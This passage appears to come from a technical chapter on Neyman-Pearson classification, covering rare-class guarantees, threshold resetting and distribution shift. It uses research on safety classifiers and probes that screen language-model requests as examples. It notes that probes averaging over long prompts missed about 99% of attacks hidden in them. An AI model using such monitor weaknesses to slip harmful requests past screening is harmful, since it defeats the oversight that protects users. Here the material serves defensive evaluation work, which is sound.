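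A guarantee based on held-out data can still be impractical when one class is rare. Tong and colleagues predicted state-led mass killings from 6,365 records, only 60 of which preceded a killing, and the error they needed to limit was missing one. Setting aside half of the 60 leaves 30 examples, which is too few to guarantee a miss rate below 7.4%, even if we accept a 10% risk that the true rate exceeds the limit.

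The rule can also set the final threshold after training with proxies, as long as the negatives are fresh. If several groups have their own false positive limits but share one threshold, you can apply the rule to each group with a smaller δ and use the highest resulting threshold. A minimum recall is harder to add, because raising the threshold can lower recall. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) limits both kinds of error by letting the classifier leave some examples undecided.

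### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the distribution changes, the effect depends on which rate is limited.

If only the proportions of the classes change, the false positive rate and recall stay the same, because each is measured within one class. The guarantee in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* therefore still holds. Precision and coverage change with the proportions. The classifier with the twenty scores had a precision of 75% when half the examples were positive, but its precision falls to 25% if only one in ten is positive.

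The false positive rate also changes if the negative examples change. In the earlier bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.3, 22% of negatives scored above the threshold. If new negatives score half a point higher on average, 35% score above it, which exceeds a 25% limit that was met in training.

Classifiers that screen requests to language models can fail this way on a large scale. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose one threshold per probe on validation data that contained only short prompts, then tested the probes on other traffic, including harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

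| Probe | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The first probe looks for the highest-scoring tokens, and a very long prompt probably contains some high scores by chance. The second averages over the prompt, so harmless text dilutes the signal from a short attack. Neither failure shows up in their false positive rates on short prompts, which are nearly identical. Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The third probe did almost as well without training on long prompts. The findings informed the probes that Google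 deployed for Gemini.

These probes had no rate constraints. With constraints, a developer could have set a separate limit for long prompts, but only after realising that long prompts needed one and collecting examples of them.

Another option is to watch for changes after deployment. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the classifier's scores, because correct labels rarely arrive in real time. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In 800 test runs, it detected 86.8% of the changes without raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. On varied production traffic, however, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent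 until the monitor was recalibrated on representative traffic.

An alarm also doesn't mean that an error rate has changed. Most of the changed data in the tests were harmful prompts, while the reference data were harmless. A rise in the share of harmful prompts changes the overall distribution of scores even if the false positive rate stays the same.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a system that uses a safety classifier's internal representations to estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong. The system reverses the most doubtful decisions and uses the same estimates to detect changes in traffic. It requests new labels when it needs repair, and retrains the classifier only if the repair fails. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. It does not guarantee a particular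 false positive rate.

If a few labelled examples from the new population are available, old data can supplement them. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, point out that meeting a limit on the old data doesn't imply meeting it on the new data, and that nobody knows in advance which limit on the old data would correspond to the one on the new data. Their method first finds models that do well on the new examples. It then looks for the lowest limit on the old data, at or above the original one, that at least one of these models can meet, and discards the models that exceed it.

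One test was detecting heavy rain at a new location, with a false positive limit of 10% and 40 new examples of each class. When the old location was informative, the method kept the false positive rate close to the limit, while training on the new examples alone exceeded it by more. The method's guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests, because it limits the average of a convex surrogate instead of the number of false positives, and its assumptions require more than 21,000 new negative examples for 95% confidence at a 10% limit.

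For a single false positive limit, resetting the threshold on fresh negatives is simpler. Harmful requests are usually rare, so most of a random sample of traffic will be negative, and reviewers mainly have to confirm that. With a limit of 0.1% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the rule by Tong and colleagues needs at least 2,995 negatives. That risk applies to each new threshold, so over twelve monthly updates the chance of at least one violation could reach 46%. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% raises the minimum to 5,478 negatives a month.
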